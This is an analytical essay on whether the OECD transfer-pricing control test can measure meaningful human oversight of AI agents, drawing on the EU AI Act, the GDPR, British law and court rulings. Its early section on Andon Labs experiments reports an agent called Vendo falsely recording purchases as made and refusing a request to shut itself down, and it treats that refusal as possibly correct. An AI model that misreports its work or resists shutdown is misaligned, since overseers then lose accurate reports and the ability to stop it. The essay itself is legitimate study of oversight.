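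The OECD expects such cases to be rare because independent companies are unlikely to do business this way. AI agents may weaken that assumption. The AI safety company Andon Labs has used them to run shops and cafés, partly to see what happens when people leave most of the decisions to software.

### Project Vend and its successors

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment with Andon Labs, Claude ran a small shop from a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit, and it chose the stock and the prices. It lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It also bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

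The control test helps to separate the experiment's risks, although no tax dispute was involved. People at the two companies chose the model, set its objective, measured the results and later changed the set-up, which are the four acts that paragraph 1.65 requires. They also limited how much money Claude started with. They therefore controlled the risk that the shop as a whole would fail, although Claude chose the cubes and their price. With so little money involved, the risk on the cubes was hardly economically significant for either company.

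Anthropic's second account, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer phase with newer models and extra shops. Claude still had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. Anthropic doesn't report how often anyone refused, so the checks may have been real decisions or only a formality.

The shop also acquired an AI "CEO" that approved financial decisions. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, while refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that the two agents used the same model and shared many weaknesses. Both were ready to fix a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions until an employee told them that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts. The AI "CEO" then cancelled the plan. Its approval had added a second agent's opinion but no human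 decision, and the correction came from an employee who happened to step in.

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. Co-founder Lukas Petersson claims that they operate without any human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. Blooloop, a trade news site, reports that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor.

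By the OECD's standard, the claim is wrong about the largest risks. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, then gave Luna 100,000 dollars and told it to make a profit. People at the lab therefore chose to take on the rent and set the budget. Moneywise quotes Petersson saying that Luna has "full autonomy", but adds that the lab's staff still approve significant purchases. They presumably also decide whether to keep the shop open. The shop had not made a profit by August 2026, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a September report that it had no customers and was losing money fast.

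It is less clear who controls the risk on the stock. Someone approving a large purchase needs some idea of what will sell, and expertise in testing AI does not show that they can judge the demand for candles or books.

People also played a larger part in deciding the dismissal that Stan reports than the headline suggests. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. The lab's staff asked Luna to look up the policy and assess whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. They had raised the question and could reject the recommendation, so the decision was theirs if they seriously considered it.

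At Andon Labs' café in Sweden, humans were less involved in smaller purchases. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". The staff knew what the kitchen could use, but apparently did not choose the orders, so perhaps no human controlled the risk of buying useless ingredients. A tax authority would have little interest in purchases this small, but it would care if PrincipalCo bought its Christmas stock in the same way.

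Andon Labs also tested an agent called Vendo on about 25 Fortune journalists, who asked it to buy supplies for a conference. According to Lichtenberg, Vendo recorded some items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the conference. Anyone who judged its work by its own notes would have been misled. When one journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, it refused.

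That refusal may have been correct, since a customer should not normally be able to shut down a supplier's system, and Andon Labs may still have been able to stop Vendo. But PrincipalCo should be able to stop its own agent without the agent's cooperation, for example by blocking its payments. If the manager can stop the purchases only by asking the agent, PrincipalCo may not meet the requirement in paragraph 1.65 that it be able to end the arrangement when it needs to.

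## What the law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act, like the tax test, requires that people be able to stop certain AI systems, but its purpose is to protect those the systems affect, such as job applicants and borrowers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a British statute of 2025 protect the same people by restricting decisions in which no human really takes part. None of these laws deals with dividing profit, so comparing them with the OECD's test takes both beyond their purpose. But regulators and judges applying these laws have, like tax authorities, encountered decisions recorded under the name of a person who did not make them.

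### Providers and deployers

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system "under its authority". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains both definitions. If ServiceCo built the buying agent and supplied it under its own name, ServiceCo would be the provider. The deployer is harder to identify, because PrincipalCo places the orders while ServiceCo's team runs the agent. Determining whose authority the agent works under would involve many of the same facts as the tax test.

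The provider's duty is in Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text. It must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
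- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 lists things that a person must be able to do, but it requires a person to act before a decision takes effect in only one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may waive this for police and border authorities.

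Article 26, also published by the European Commission, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. "Support" could include enough time to review the output, but Article 26 does not mention time.

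Lawyers disagree about how much Article 26 requires of deployers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that a provider must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but that deployers do not have to follow the provider's recommendations. They read the monitoring duty as passive observation. Baum and colleagues read the article more broadly. They think writing an agenda for an agent could be a legal duty, because deployers must take organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions.

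Article 26 gives Baum and colleagues some support. It leaves a deployer free to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures, which implies that the deployer will implement them. On either reading, however, a deployer could appoint a trained employee with full authority to stop the system, and if she approved everything without thinking, it would be hard to identify a provision of Article 26 that the deployer had broken.

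### Which business uses the AI Act covers

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Apart from AI in regulated products, *Annex III* to the Act lists them by purpose. The uses most relevant to business are:

- recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers, and allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits;
- judging whether individuals are creditworthy, except to detect fraud;
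- assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

The list does not include buying kitchen appliances or pricing clothes. It also does not cover Allianz's claims for spoiled food, because they are not about life or health insurance. For health insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing but not refusing claims, so that item might not cover a private insurer that rejected claims as Cigna did.

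Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot exempt a system from high-risk classification "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Classification depends on what the system is for. A provider may exempt a system that only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment, provided that it does not profile people. The Commission would also assess connected agents as a whole, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing recruitment among seven agents with minor tasks.

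Suppose PrincipalCo's agent also decided how much credit to give the shops. If a shop is a company, the Commission would not treat its credit assessment as high-risk, even if the assessment covered the owner's ability to back a company loan. A sole trader is an individual, but in one of the Commission's examples, a system that scores an unincorporated business using only business data does not count as evaluating an individual. PrincipalCo's agent would come closer to the high-risk category if it looked at a shopkeeper's personal finances.

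Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose agent may count as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. A company that uses an ordinary agent for a high-risk purpose can also legally become its provider. ServiceCo, for example, could take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's if it let the buying agent choose which warehouse workers to dismiss.

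Classification is still uncertain. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent. The Act was not yet final then, so the figure may now be lower.

The duties also start later than planned. The rules for uses on the list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. As of late 2026, therefore, no deployer has to comply with Article 26. The Commission's draft on classification is not binding, and it has not yet issued its guidelines on the duties themselves.

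### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or dismissing a worker can qualify. According to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, regulators treat this as a ban with three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

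The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR gives companies a reason to add a human to automated decisions. The Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, recognised this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that a company cannot escape Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

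This is close to paragraph 1.66 of the OECD Guidelines, under which formal approval does not count as a decision. The tax test has no equivalent to the affected person's contribution. For example, a shop that PrincipalCo's agent stops supplying has no right to be heard on who controls the stock risk.

The draft guidelines illustrated the boundary with two loans. In one, a human uses an automated profile to decide whether to lend. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the answer without meaningful human input. Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed the warning against fabricated human involvement but wanted the guidance to distinguish these cases more strongly. The difference may be very small in practice, since a loan officer who sees only the profile has no other information to check it against.

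### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice considered this situation in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a general account of its methods but would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

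The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA and the bank usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

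HMRC also looks for the point at which the decision was really made, and discounts a later formality. But a tax authority needs to find a person who made the decision, whereas the Court of Justice could treat a calculation as the decision. Under the GDPR, a finding that the machine decided is usable because it triggers the ban and the safeguards.

The Court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. How often a loan officer agrees with the score would not establish how strongly the officer relies on it, just as an approval rate does not show whether PrincipalCo's manager decides. The bank would need other evidence of what its officer did.

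### Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal clarified what such evidence might have to show when it ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for suspected fraud. It said that software had only flagged the suspicious behaviour, and that employees on a specialist risk team had then investigated and agreed on each dismissal. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

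The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the dismissals was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained how qualified those employees were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. The court therefore treated the dismissals as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. In October 2023 another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros for failing to comply properly.

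In the related rulings, the appeal court applied the same law to other decisions that the companies' software made about drivers, including allocating rides, setting fares and calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. It did not accept that trade secrets justified giving no useful explanation.

Uber lost the dismissal case because it could not prove that its employees had done enough, even though it described a procedure with more than one human reviewer. The ruling does not establish that they did nothing. Much like the English tribunal in Laerstate, the Amsterdam judges looked for evidence of what the people who approved the decision knew and whether they considered the individual case. An organisation chart with human reviewers on it is therefore weak evidence for a company that uses agents. The reviewer's notes on the driver's explanation and a record of cases in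 which she overruled the software would be better evidence.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then changed this part of it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A company assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not set a minimum for how long a person must spend or what she must read, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

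The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, addressed the question before the Act in its guidance on AI and data protection. It expects reviewers to take an active part and not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

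The Act also now lets British companies make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Removing the default ban weakens protection in one respect, but it also gives companies less reason to employ people who click "approve" only to keep a decision from counting as automated. A lender that admits its agent refuses loans, and has a competent person hear complaints, may treat applicants better than one that pretends an employee considered every file.

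### The rules side by side

The table compares these laws with the OECD's test. The entries for the GDPR and the British Act include the regulators' guidance.

| | OECD control test | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | British Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | In the particular risk | "Necessary" competence and training | Enough to change the decision | Enough to go against the recommendation |
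| Information | What the decision requires, with authority to obtain it | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | All relevant data, including what the person affected adds | All available data and other relevant factors |
| Authority to refuse | To decline the risk and choose the response | To override, reverse or stop | To change the decision | To go against the recommendation |
| Time | HMRC considers it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though a thorough assessment takes time | No minimum |
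| Proof that the person decided | Conduct, not signatures or minutes | None required, though the deployer keeps logs | The company must show more than a symbolic part, as Uber could not | The company must consider how far profiling produced the decision |
| Consequence of failure | Another company gets the risk and the profit | Fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | Decision unlawful unless an exception applies; fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent | Safeguards become compulsory; fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent for breaches |

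Apart from the rule on biometric matches, Article 14 requires only that oversight be possible. Article 26 requires a deployer to appoint an overseer and monitor the system, so some oversight must happen, but a human need not decide each case. The rules in the other three columns are stricter about what counts as a decision, but they apply only if the company wants a particular result. The OECD doesn't require PrincipalCo to control its stock risk, but PrincipalCo loses the profit if it doesn't. A lender can use a fully automated process if it meets the conditions for doing so, and it has to prove that a human took part only if it claims that a human did.

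Companies could therefore satisfy the AI Act with an overseer who would fail the tax test. A manager could also pass the tax test but fall short of the AI Act if she makes excellent decisions about credit risk using data that is unfair to some applicants. She controls the risk to the lender's profit, and the OECD does not consider whether she protects the applicants.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how the EU's own institutions use personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that effective oversight depends largely on the design of the system and the organisation around the overseer, and that adding a person to the process is not enough in itself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for the overseer: enough power over the system, access to the relevant information,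 self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The laws and the tax test all deal with power and information in some way, but hardly with intentions. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may have all the abilities that Article 14 lists but not want to use them.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, thinks badly designed review is only part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that requiring this oversight legitimises systems that governments should perhaps not use at all. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who checks it, and when the algorithm does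 harm, the agency and the software's supplier can blame that employee.

Green would require a government agency to justify a system before adopting it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Green's argument is about government, where citizens often can't go elsewhere, so it needs some adjustment for businesses.

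One reply is that the evidence on human performance is more mixed than Green's first criticism suggests. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command, but the participants in Yan's simulation stopped more than half of the agent's overreach, and reviewers of debt cases became more accurate with AI assistance. Whether a person can oversee a system depends on the task. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein objects that researchers draw general conclusions from highly stylised experiments and treat oversight as if it were all the same. He distinguishes between laws that use the human as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as an input to a supply chain. Article 22 seems to fit the first description and Article 14 the second.

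However, Goldenfein does not defend the current rules. He finds the empirical record consistently discouraging and argues that organisations use oversight as a management tool to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. This makes Green's second criticism more plausible for businesses, because a company may value the overseer for her effect on its legal position even if she stops nothing.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar who also worked on the paper by Baum and colleagues, accepts that overseers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), he proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, much as democracies do with officials. Overseers might have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms and decide with others. Uber's procedure with several reviewers shows that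 collective decisions alone are not enough.

These replies do not refute Green's requirement for evidence before deployment, and a company could meet it cheaply. Before using an agent to screen loan applications, a bank could plant unfair refusals among the agent's recommendations and measure how many the proposed reviewers reverse. If they reverse only one in seven, the bank should not tell a regulator that human review makes the system safe. The AI Act does not clearly require deployers to run such a test.

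### Applying the rules to agents

The AI Act covers agents, although lawmakers did not write it with them in mind. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate legal category, but the existing definitions are broad enough to include them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people overseeing agents can realistically have the abilities listed in Article 14. An automatic shutdown works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, and an agent may get into situations nobody foresaw. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe state to return to, which may no longer exist once it has sent a payment or dismissed a worker. They add that the company that builds the agent has to help overseers understand its limits, but often buys the underlying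 model from another company, which need not disclose enough about how the model behaves.

Browne, Capel and colleagues (2026), in *Double Agents*, a paper for a European federation of data protection officers, note that Article 14 and Article 22 may both apply to the same agent. They expect reviewers to struggle with the number of small decisions an agent makes each minute. Reviewers may not even know what normal behaviour looks like, because an agent can decide to use a new tool or change its approach halfway through a task. Browne and colleagues still insist that no agent should operate outside real human control, though they accept that mature arrangements for providing it do not yet exist.

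Baum and colleagues are more optimistic about the law than about the technology. They argue that limits set in advance can satisfy Article 14, because an agenda that people can inspect and revise helps them monitor the agent, interpret its behaviour and intervene. It is unclear whether writing a detailed agenda modifies the system enough to make the deployer its provider. If it does, the companies that try hardest to direct their agents would take on the heaviest duties, an odd result for a law meant to encourage oversight.

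Article 22 is also hard to apply to agents because it covers "a decision", and an agent may take hundreds of steps before a person sees anything. Suppose an agent reads 500 job applications and gives a manager the ten it ranks highest. She interviews all ten carefully and hires one. She has clearly made a decision about those ten, but she never saw the other 490 applications. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the agent's shortlist could itself be the decision about those 490 applicants, even though a competent human with full authority made the appointment.

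## Where a tax test fits human oversight and where it does not

Someone who applied the OECD's control test to the 490 rejected job applicants would find that nobody capable of judging them had done so. That is useful to know, and it suggests that a test for dividing profit could also help to check human oversight. Neither the tax sources nor the research on oversight makes this argument. Put together from both, it runs as follows:

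1. Applying the control test shows who really makes the decisions about a risk.
2. Human oversight of an AI agent is meaningful only if a human really makes the decisions about the risks of what the agent does.
3. Therefore, oversight is meaningful only if a human meets the conditions of the test, which are decision capability and actual performance.

The conclusion gives only necessary conditions, so a manager could meet them and still approve something dangerous. It also assumes that everyone who really decides would pass the test, which is false if taken literally. In Wood v Holden, a badly informed decision still counted as a decision, but it would fail the OECD's test.

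The argument therefore needs a stronger second premise, that a human makes the decisions and knows enough to judge them. This is a reasonable requirement for an overseer, since few people would be reassured if someone who can't read a programming language chose which code to release.

### The purchases in Luxembourg

Past disputes offer some evidence of whether judges and tax officials can find the real decision-maker. Few have ended in rulings, because companies and tax authorities usually settle, but Collier and Dykes discuss several rulings from Sweden.

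The clearest case concerns Meda AB, the Swedish parent of a pharmaceutical group. In 2010 it set up a subsidiary in Luxembourg, which bought rights to medicines from outside companies in four large deals in 2011 and 2012. Under the group's contracts, the subsidiary kept the profit left after the group's other companies had received a routine fee. The Swedish Tax Agency argued that the parent had controlled the risk of the purchases. Meda replied that the subsidiary's board had controlled it, and that the law allowed the agency to consider only the contracts.

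The Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm ruled for the agency on 10 April 2024. Jacobsen and Ahtiainen describe the evidence, much of which concerned timing, in *Decoding intellectual property ownership*. The parent's board discussed the purchases long before the subsidiary's minutes mentioned them, and authorised the parent's chief executive to buy at a specified price. It decided on the first purchase before the subsidiary had started operating, and the subsidiary's minutes did not mention that purchase until three days before completion. The parent also announced one of the purchases in a press release before the subsidiary's board had dealt with it. The subsidiary's few employees lacked the experience to make such purchases, and its chief executive took part only under other people's direction.

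The court left the subsidiary with a fee for administrative services and a risk-free return. Sixty per cent of the remaining profit went to the parent and 40 per cent to other group companies that had influenced the purchases. According to Edesten and Yildiz, in *Swedish Tax Agency prevails in case involving TP and intangibles*, the decision overturned a lower court's ruling, and the Supreme Administrative Court refused Meda leave to appeal.

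The same comparison of dates would work for an AI agent, because it would show whether PrincipalCo's manager approved an order before or after the agent committed the company to it.

### When a veto counts as control

Other Swedish rulings give less support to the first premise. In *Risk control in group restructurings*, Sedlar and Berntö describe three cases: Datawatch (2020), Twilio (2024) and Perforce (2025). In each, an American group bought a Swedish software company. The Swedish company still owned its software and licensed it to the new parent, and nearly all of its staff stayed and kept developing products. The tax agency argued that control had moved to the United States, and taxed the Swedish company as if it had sold the software. The agency won all three cases, though Perforce has appealed.

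Sedlar and Berntö think the courts confused formal authority with control. In Datawatch, the court relied mainly on the parent's ability to veto product development and did not examine whether the parent knew enough about the products to judge the risks. International Tax Review's *MNEs to face obstacles in acquiring Swedish companies with significant IP* reports the same reasoning, that the parent always knew about development plans and could always block them.

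Sedlar and Berntö advise companies on tax, so they have an interest in the outcome, and an American software group may well have had the necessary experts. But their objection is serious for anyone who wants to borrow the test. PrincipalCo's manager is also informed of every order and can block it. If that were enough, she would control all 75,000 orders a year, including those she approves without reading. The OECD's text requires competence as well as authority, so it does not support that interpretation. A regulator borrowing the test should therefore take it from the Guidelines and Meda, not from Datawatch.

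A tax authority can also be too quick to decide that a company with few staff controls nothing. In the Pandox case, a Swedish group had bought foreign companies that owned hotels and earned rent from outside operators. The hotel companies had few employees, and senior staff in Sweden were heavily involved in the purchases. The tax agency wanted to leave the hotel companies with a risk-free return and tax the rest of the profit in Sweden. A Stockholm court rejected this in February 2022 because the agency had not shown that the hotel companies failed the control test, or that the parent was materially involved in decisions after the purchases. The hotel companies also had long-term leases in place when the group bought them.

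In *Swedish Administrative Court Rules in Favour of the Taxpayer*, von Oelreich and Ericson (2022) used a case about control and substance to question the OECD's emphasis on people in industries where local buildings or equipment earn much of the revenue. A hotel lease keeps producing rent regardless of who works in the office. An AI agent can similarly keep placing orders under settings someone chose years earlier, so an investigator who interviews only current staff may miss the most important decision.

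Sweden's highest tax court has not yet ruled on a case like Meda or Datawatch. In October 2025 it accepted that the location of significant people functions should determine which risks belong to a branch, according to TPguidelines' *Sweden vs Essity Treasury B.V. Holland*. In its May 2026 ruling on the aluminium producer Kubal, the court relied instead on who was exposed to the cost, which the OECD distinguishes from who made the decision. Kubal had ended an electricity contract early, in consultation with its parent, Rusal, and the tax agency would not let it deduct the 211 million kronor it paid in damages. RegFollower reports that the court annulled the agency's adjustment because a Jersey company in the group, which reimbursed Kubal's costs, bore most of the exposure to electricity prices.

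### The dispute among tax scholars

Collier and Dykes object to the OECD's general approach as well as to particular rulings. In 1979 the OECD allowed tax authorities to disregard the actual deal only in exceptional cases, because otherwise the authority would be substituting its judgement for that of the business. Since the 2015 reform, authorities have routinely tested contracts against conduct. Collier and Dykes think the OECD made this change with too little thought about how conduct can reveal the terms of a deal. They argue that the results often resemble dividing profit by formula, which the OECD officially rejects, with the location of senior decision-makers as the main factor.

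Meda illustrates their complaint. The court divided the profit without specifying what contract the parent and its subsidiary should have had, and held that it was unreasonable to expect the agency to provide market evidence for such an unusual arrangement. Courts elsewhere have expected more from tax agencies. In a dispute with the uranium producer Cameco, a Canadian judge held that the law "does not contemplate replacing the existing transaction with nothing". That case concerned a different test, whether independent companies would have made the deal at all, but the demand for replacement terms would apply to either test.

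Supporters of the framework think much of this is overthinking. Michael McDonald, whom Collier and Dykes quote, calls it an "innocuous and even obvious adjustment" to replace contract terms that a company does not consistently follow. Andreas Bullen (2011) called reallocation based on conduct "rather uncontroversial", though he also listed rights that would be hard to infer from conduct. Both remarks apply better to a company that ignores its contract than to Meda's subsidiary, which seems to have followed its contract while others made the decisions.

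HMRC defends the control test by arguing that moving a risk to the company that controls it recognises the substance of the companies' actual deal rather than replacing that deal with another. It answers the complaint that decisions in large groups are hard to locate by saying that an authority need only examine the economically significant risks, which managers already watch closely. Supporters can also point to the abuse of contracts that prompted the reform, and Collier and Dykes agree that relying on contracts alone would be open to abuse.

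Collier and Dykes's criticism barely weakens the first premise, because they accept conduct as reliable evidence for simpler questions, such as whether a company really provided a service promised in a contract. Whether an overseer really oversaw an agent is a question of that kind. HMRC's defence is less helpful here than it looks, because it depends on an investigator being able to find the point at which someone made a decision. When an agent makes the choice, there may be no such point and nobody in control.

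### How much control, and whose

When the company named in the contract fails the control test, a tax authority looks for the company with the most control, even if that is very little. Suppose an agent proposes 20 seriously bad orders a year. PrincipalCo's manager stops three of them, and ServiceCo's team stops another. PrincipalCo has more control by this crude measure, but 16 bad orders still go through.

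The OECD uses comparison only as a fallback, but the rest of its test sets no explicit minimum amount of control, so it doesn't provide a safety standard either. A standard for oversight has to be based on the harm. If each bad order would cost 50,000 euros and PrincipalCo can tolerate losing 200,000 a year, its manager needs to stop 16 of the 20. If she can't, perhaps the agent should not place such orders, whereas a tax authority must still allocate the profit to someone.

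Another difference is that the tax test applies to a company as a whole, while an agent's order goes to one manager. PrincipalCo might employ someone who understands air fryers, someone who understands the agent and someone with authority to refuse an order, who together seem to meet the OECD's requirements. But if the manager who approves orders never talks to the other two, a bad order can get through, and each of the three can truthfully say that the knowledge or authority they lacked was someone else's responsibility.

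A buyer at PrincipalCo and an engineer at ServiceCo might review the agent together every morning and do it well. Who employs them makes no difference to oversight, but for tax purposes their work belongs to two companies, which may disagree about the reward.

This difference is easy to fix, because investigators applying the tax test already look at individuals. The court in Meda considered what the subsidiary's few employees could do, and HMRC considers whether a particular marketing executive can judge product development. An oversight test should apply to either one person or a team whose members share what they know before the agent acts.

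### Harm to people outside the company

The meaning of risk needs a larger change, because the OECD considers only the objectives of the business. Its list of sources of risk covers politics, transport, computer systems, accidents and natural disasters, but only for how they might affect the company. By this measure, a warehouse full of unsold goods is a serious risk even though it injures nobody.

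Suppose PrincipalCo's agent buys 10,000 air fryers from a cheap manufacturer, and one in 2,000 has a fault that starts a fire. On average, there will be five fires, which at 100,000 euros each do 500,000 euros of damage, not counting injuries. PrincipalCo is insured against such claims for 10,000 euros a year. Because the insurance is cheap, a tax authority might drop this risk at the first of the six steps, as with the factory fire in HMRC's example, and never ask who decided to sell the air fryers.

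A company's interests often overlap with other people's. The OECD's examples include the risk of a product recall, and fires in customers' kitchens would also damage PrincipalCo's reputation. But the interests overlap least when the people harmed don't know what caused the harm or can't afford to sue, which is also when oversight matters most. For example, an employer loses no money when a rejected job applicant never learns that an agent misread her application.

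The rest of the analysis still works if the investigator starts by listing the ways the agent's purchases could hurt customers, workers or suppliers, instead of the uncertainties that affect PrincipalCo's profit. For each danger, the investigator could then ask who is capable of deciding whether to accept it and who did decide. A sales expert might control the risk of unsold stock but be incapable of judging the danger of a faulty heating element.

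### Bad decisions and good machines

Someone can control a risk and still make a bad decision about it. The result in Meda would presumably have been the same if all four purchases had been disastrous. Likewise, a manager with ten years' experience could read and understand the fire reports and carry on selling, in which case she would control the risk without making her customers any safer.

This is compatible with the argument for borrowing the test, which concerns only what is necessary, but it limits what a company may claim. A company that says "a competent person decided this" is telling people who is responsible. Anyone who wants to know whether the air fryers are safe has to look at the decision itself. Knowing who made it still helps, because other people can then ask for her reasons and perhaps overrule her.

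Automated checks raise a harder problem because they challenge the second premise. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, software blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and people refused 13.6 per cent. A competent, attentive reviewer might do better than those testers, who were mostly not deciding anything. Suppose she stops 700 of every 1,000 dangerous actions, while an automated check with nobody competent behind it stops 890. Her company has real human control but lets through 300 dangerous actions, compared with 110 at the company using the check.

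The argument has a problem here because "meaningful" can mean two things. If it means that oversight prevents harm, the second premise is false, since software may prevent more harm than a human who really decides. It could instead mean that people decide which risks to take. The premise is then true almost by definition, but the conclusion is about who governs the agent and implies little about how many accidents it causes.

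People still have practical reasons to want human control in that second sense. In the OECD's terms, a check is risk mitigation, so people still have to direct it. They have to decide what it should block, measure what it misses and notice when a new version of the agent makes different mistakes. A check for destructive commands also does not address whether PrincipalCo should sell cheap air fryers at all.

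Using both kinds of protection is better than using either alone. But if a company can use only one to review thousands of routine actions, and its aim is to prevent harm, the evidence so far favours the automated check. Its people should then spend their time on the larger decisions, where their judgement has more effect.

### Who gains from showing control

Companies' reasons for showing that control is in a particular place can change with their profits. Maini and Das, advising technology and media groups, observe that while a business is making losses, it may be important to show that local companies contribute no control. Once the business is profitable, it may be more important to show that they don't share control. They also suggest monitoring indicators, such as each company's share of senior staff, that could trigger a review.

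Tax authorities are not neutral either. Collier and Dykes report that auditors typically concentrate on the most senior people in their country and argue that the country is entitled to more of the profit because of them. When the local company makes losses, an authority may argue instead that the important decisions are made elsewhere. Dykes's firm represents companies in such disputes, so this is one side's account, but it is what one would expect when both sides have money at stake.

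The PrincipalCo example shows that this may have little to do with oversight. In that example, controlling the stock risk was worth an average of 500,000 euros a year in profit. If the tax rate on profit is 15 percentage points lower in PrincipalCo's country than in ServiceCo's, the group could save about 75,000 euros a year by moving ServiceCo's three appliance buyers to PrincipalCo. The move would be genuine, and PrincipalCo might then pass the control test. But the same people would make the same choices from a different office, and the agent would place as many bad orders as before.

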